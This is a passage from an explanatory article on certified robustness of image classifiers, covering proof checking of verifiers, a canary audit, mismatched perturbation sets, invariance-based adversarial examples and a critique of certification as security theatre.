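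A verifier can also output a proof for a separate program to check. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that each early method of producing these proofs was tied to one verifier, so it could not be used to test others. In 2025 Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer proposed a common format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. The format records the tree of splits on whether neurons are on or off, which most branch-and-bound verifiers already build.

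For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the tree consists of the three cases from the section on tightening bounds. The checker has to confirm that these cases cover every on-off pattern and that the margin is positive in each case. The check doesn't depend on why the verifier split the first neuron before the second, how it searched for slopes, or how it divided work between processors. A bug in any of those parts can therefore produce a proof that fails the check, but it can't cause the checker to accept a false claim.

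The user still has to trust the checker, including its arithmetic, though the checker can be much simpler than the verifier. Checking also takes extra time, and even a correct proof about real numbers doesn't cover the rounding in the deployed network. The VNN-COMP organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Until then, users can check certificates in practice by running a strong attack on every certified image, repeating a sample of the proofs with an unrelated verifier, and testing the exact version of the software on planted counterexamples.

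### An audit with deliberately mislabelled images

Attacks on certified images are more likely to expose a fault if they target a network's weakest points. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes how to create such points with mislabeled training images, called canaries. The auditors relabeled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with the class that another network ranked second, trained a network on the altered data, and selected the canaries for which it had learned the wrong label. They then attacked these images to try to make the network predict the original label.

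No attack succeeded within a certified radius for either a network trained with CROWN-IBP or one using randomised smoothing. This agrees with the theory, but failed attacks are only modest evidence that the software is correct.

The audit was more informative about how much the guarantees vary between images. For CROWN-IBP, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0459 on regular images and 0.0090 on canaries. For smoothing, the ℓ2 radius fell from 0.449 to 0.061. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had no certified radius at all. The networks' overall robust accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed these weak points by itself. If some inputs matter more than others in a system, it is worth checking their certified radii separately.

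### Attacks outside the perturbation set

An attacker does not have to stay within the perturbation set. A sticker on a road sign can change a small patch of the image by far more than the eight grey levels that an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 allows. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can turn black pixels at the edge of a stroke white. That change is far outside any ball that verifiers can handle.

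The same problem arises between norms, where a certificate with a large radius in one norm can guarantee very little in another. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion, which depends on the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change only up to 8/255, because the attacker could concentrate the whole change on one input.

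The remedy is to build the perturbation set from what an attacker or the environment can do. A few VNN-COMP problems already do this. In one group of these problems, the first part of the network generates sheared versions of a digit and the second part classifies them, so a small ball around the generator's input represents a range of realistic distortions. The certificate covers only the images that the generator can produce, so its usefulness depends on how well the generator reproduces real distortions.

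Another set, MetaRoom, covers movements of a camera in a room. For each movement, its designers computed the range of values that every pixel can take and gave the verifier the resulting box. The box also contains many images that no camera position could produce, which makes the problem unnecessarily hard. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much more than that in normal use, so these certificates demonstrate the method but do not yet provide a useful guarantee.

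Preprocessing can cause a mismatch even when the attacker stays inside an ℓ∞ ball. Many systems divide each pixel value by a standard deviation before passing it to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an ε of 8/255 on the original image becomes about 0.125 at the network's input, and a certificate for 8/255 at the network's input covers a change of only two grey levels in the original image. Cropping, resizing and compression also change the perturbation set. You can account for these changes by including the preprocessing in the verified network or by converting the perturbation set step by step.

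### When the true class changes inside the set

The perturbation set can also be too large. A robustness certificate assumes that every image in the set belongs to the same class as the original. If some don't, a network certified to give the same answer across the whole set must be wrong on part of it.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They altered MNIST digits within the limits for which a network was provably robust, then asked people to label the results. People now saw a different digit, but the network's answer stayed the same, as the certificate had guaranteed. The researchers called these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network fails to respond to a change that matters.

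A large ε allows this. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can erase any stroke with a brightness of up to 0.4 and draw a new one up to that brightness, which may be enough to open the loop of a digit or close a gap.

Training for robustness can make such errors more common. Suppose people would assign the point (1, 0) in the two-neuron example to the rival class. With c = 1.8 the margin there is −0.2, so the network also assigns it to the rival class. Raising c to 2.2 makes the network certifiable over the whole square, but it then misclassifies (1, 0). On a standard test, this change would count as an improvement in certified accuracy.

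Measuring the distances between images in a dataset, as in the previous section, can't rule out that ε is too large. The altered digits were new images, so a person has to look at them to know their class. A better check is to push some test images towards another class, changing them as much as ε allows, and ask people to label them. If the labels change, ε is too large for that task, whatever the certified accuracy.

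### What a certificate proves about a new input

Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and stable. A new image has no label, so its certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

The network 1 − |x| from the section on loose bounds shows the difference. It assigns an input to the positive class if its output is above zero, and 0 belongs to that class. Suppose an attacker changes the input from 0 to 1.5. The output is now −0.5, so the network classifies the altered input as negative. Any further change smaller than 0.5 leaves the output below zero, so the altered input has a valid certificate for the wrong class, with a radius of just under 0.5.

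Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but doesn't indicate whether someone has already changed the input. In the canary audit, for example, about 95% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a positive certified radius, although the auditors had deliberately trained the network on the wrong label for each one.

A certificate on an altered input can still be useful. If the received image x′ is within ε of the original x, a certificate of radius ε around x′ also covers x, so it proves that the network would have given the same answer on the original. If a change alters the answer, the certified radius at the altered input must therefore be smaller than the change. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 1.5, and the certified radius at the new point was below 0.5.

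Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the answer constant if the attacker stays within ε, but they call it a heuristic without theoretical backing that attacked inputs have smaller certificates. They are right when attacked inputs are compared with typical clean inputs, many of which also have small radii, so a small radius doesn't prove an attack. But the limit in the previous paragraph is a theorem, and it supports a rule under which the system accepts an answer only if its certified radius is at least ε and sends all other inputs to a person or a fallback system. An attacker who stays within ε can then cause refusals but can't change an accepted answer.

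AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 classifies 54% of the test images correctly but only 36% correctly with a certificate, so refusing uncertified inputs would discard a third of its correct answers. The rule would also accept wrong answers that have a certificate. Suppose that out of 100 labelled images, 36 have a certificate for the correct class and 9 for a wrong one. The system would accept 45 answers, of which 80% are correct. This percentage can't be calculated from the certified accuracy of 36% alone, so a user of the rule has to measure it separately, on images like those the system will receive.

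### Does certification amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security and may amount to "security theater". None of their arguments shows a certification theorem to be false. Their central point is that a certificate can hold for a wrong answer, which follows directly from the definition. This undermines descriptions of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assume that the original answer was right. Academic papers can assume this because their test images have labels.

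Some of their other objections are to the methods' current limits, which better wording wouldn't fix. Certified radii are often so small that they exclude some changes too slight for people to notice. The methods that propagate bounds need a lot of memory and computation, and researchers have tested them mainly on a few standard image datasets. The accuracy figures and network sizes in the earlier sections support this assessment. Cullen and colleagues also find that certification software is not ready for secure deployment, and propose a shared, openly audited library like the one for differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. The rounding failures and the bugs found with SoundnessBench are good reasons to build one.

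They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing how far from an input to search, and they recommend giving only trusted people access to the certificates. This makes sense for a system whose weights are secret. But an attacker who has the weights of an ordinary network can run a verifier on it, so hiding the radii would achieve little.

Whether certification is security theatre depends on how people behave. Cullen and colleagues worry that an organisation with a certified network will neglect other protections, and that certificates will make developers complacent. They draw a parallel with privacy guarantees that became little more than advertising. The worry is plausible, but they present no study of people who use certified networks, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also consider the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. This holds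 as long as the user keeps the other protections in place, which a certificate neither requires nor prevents.
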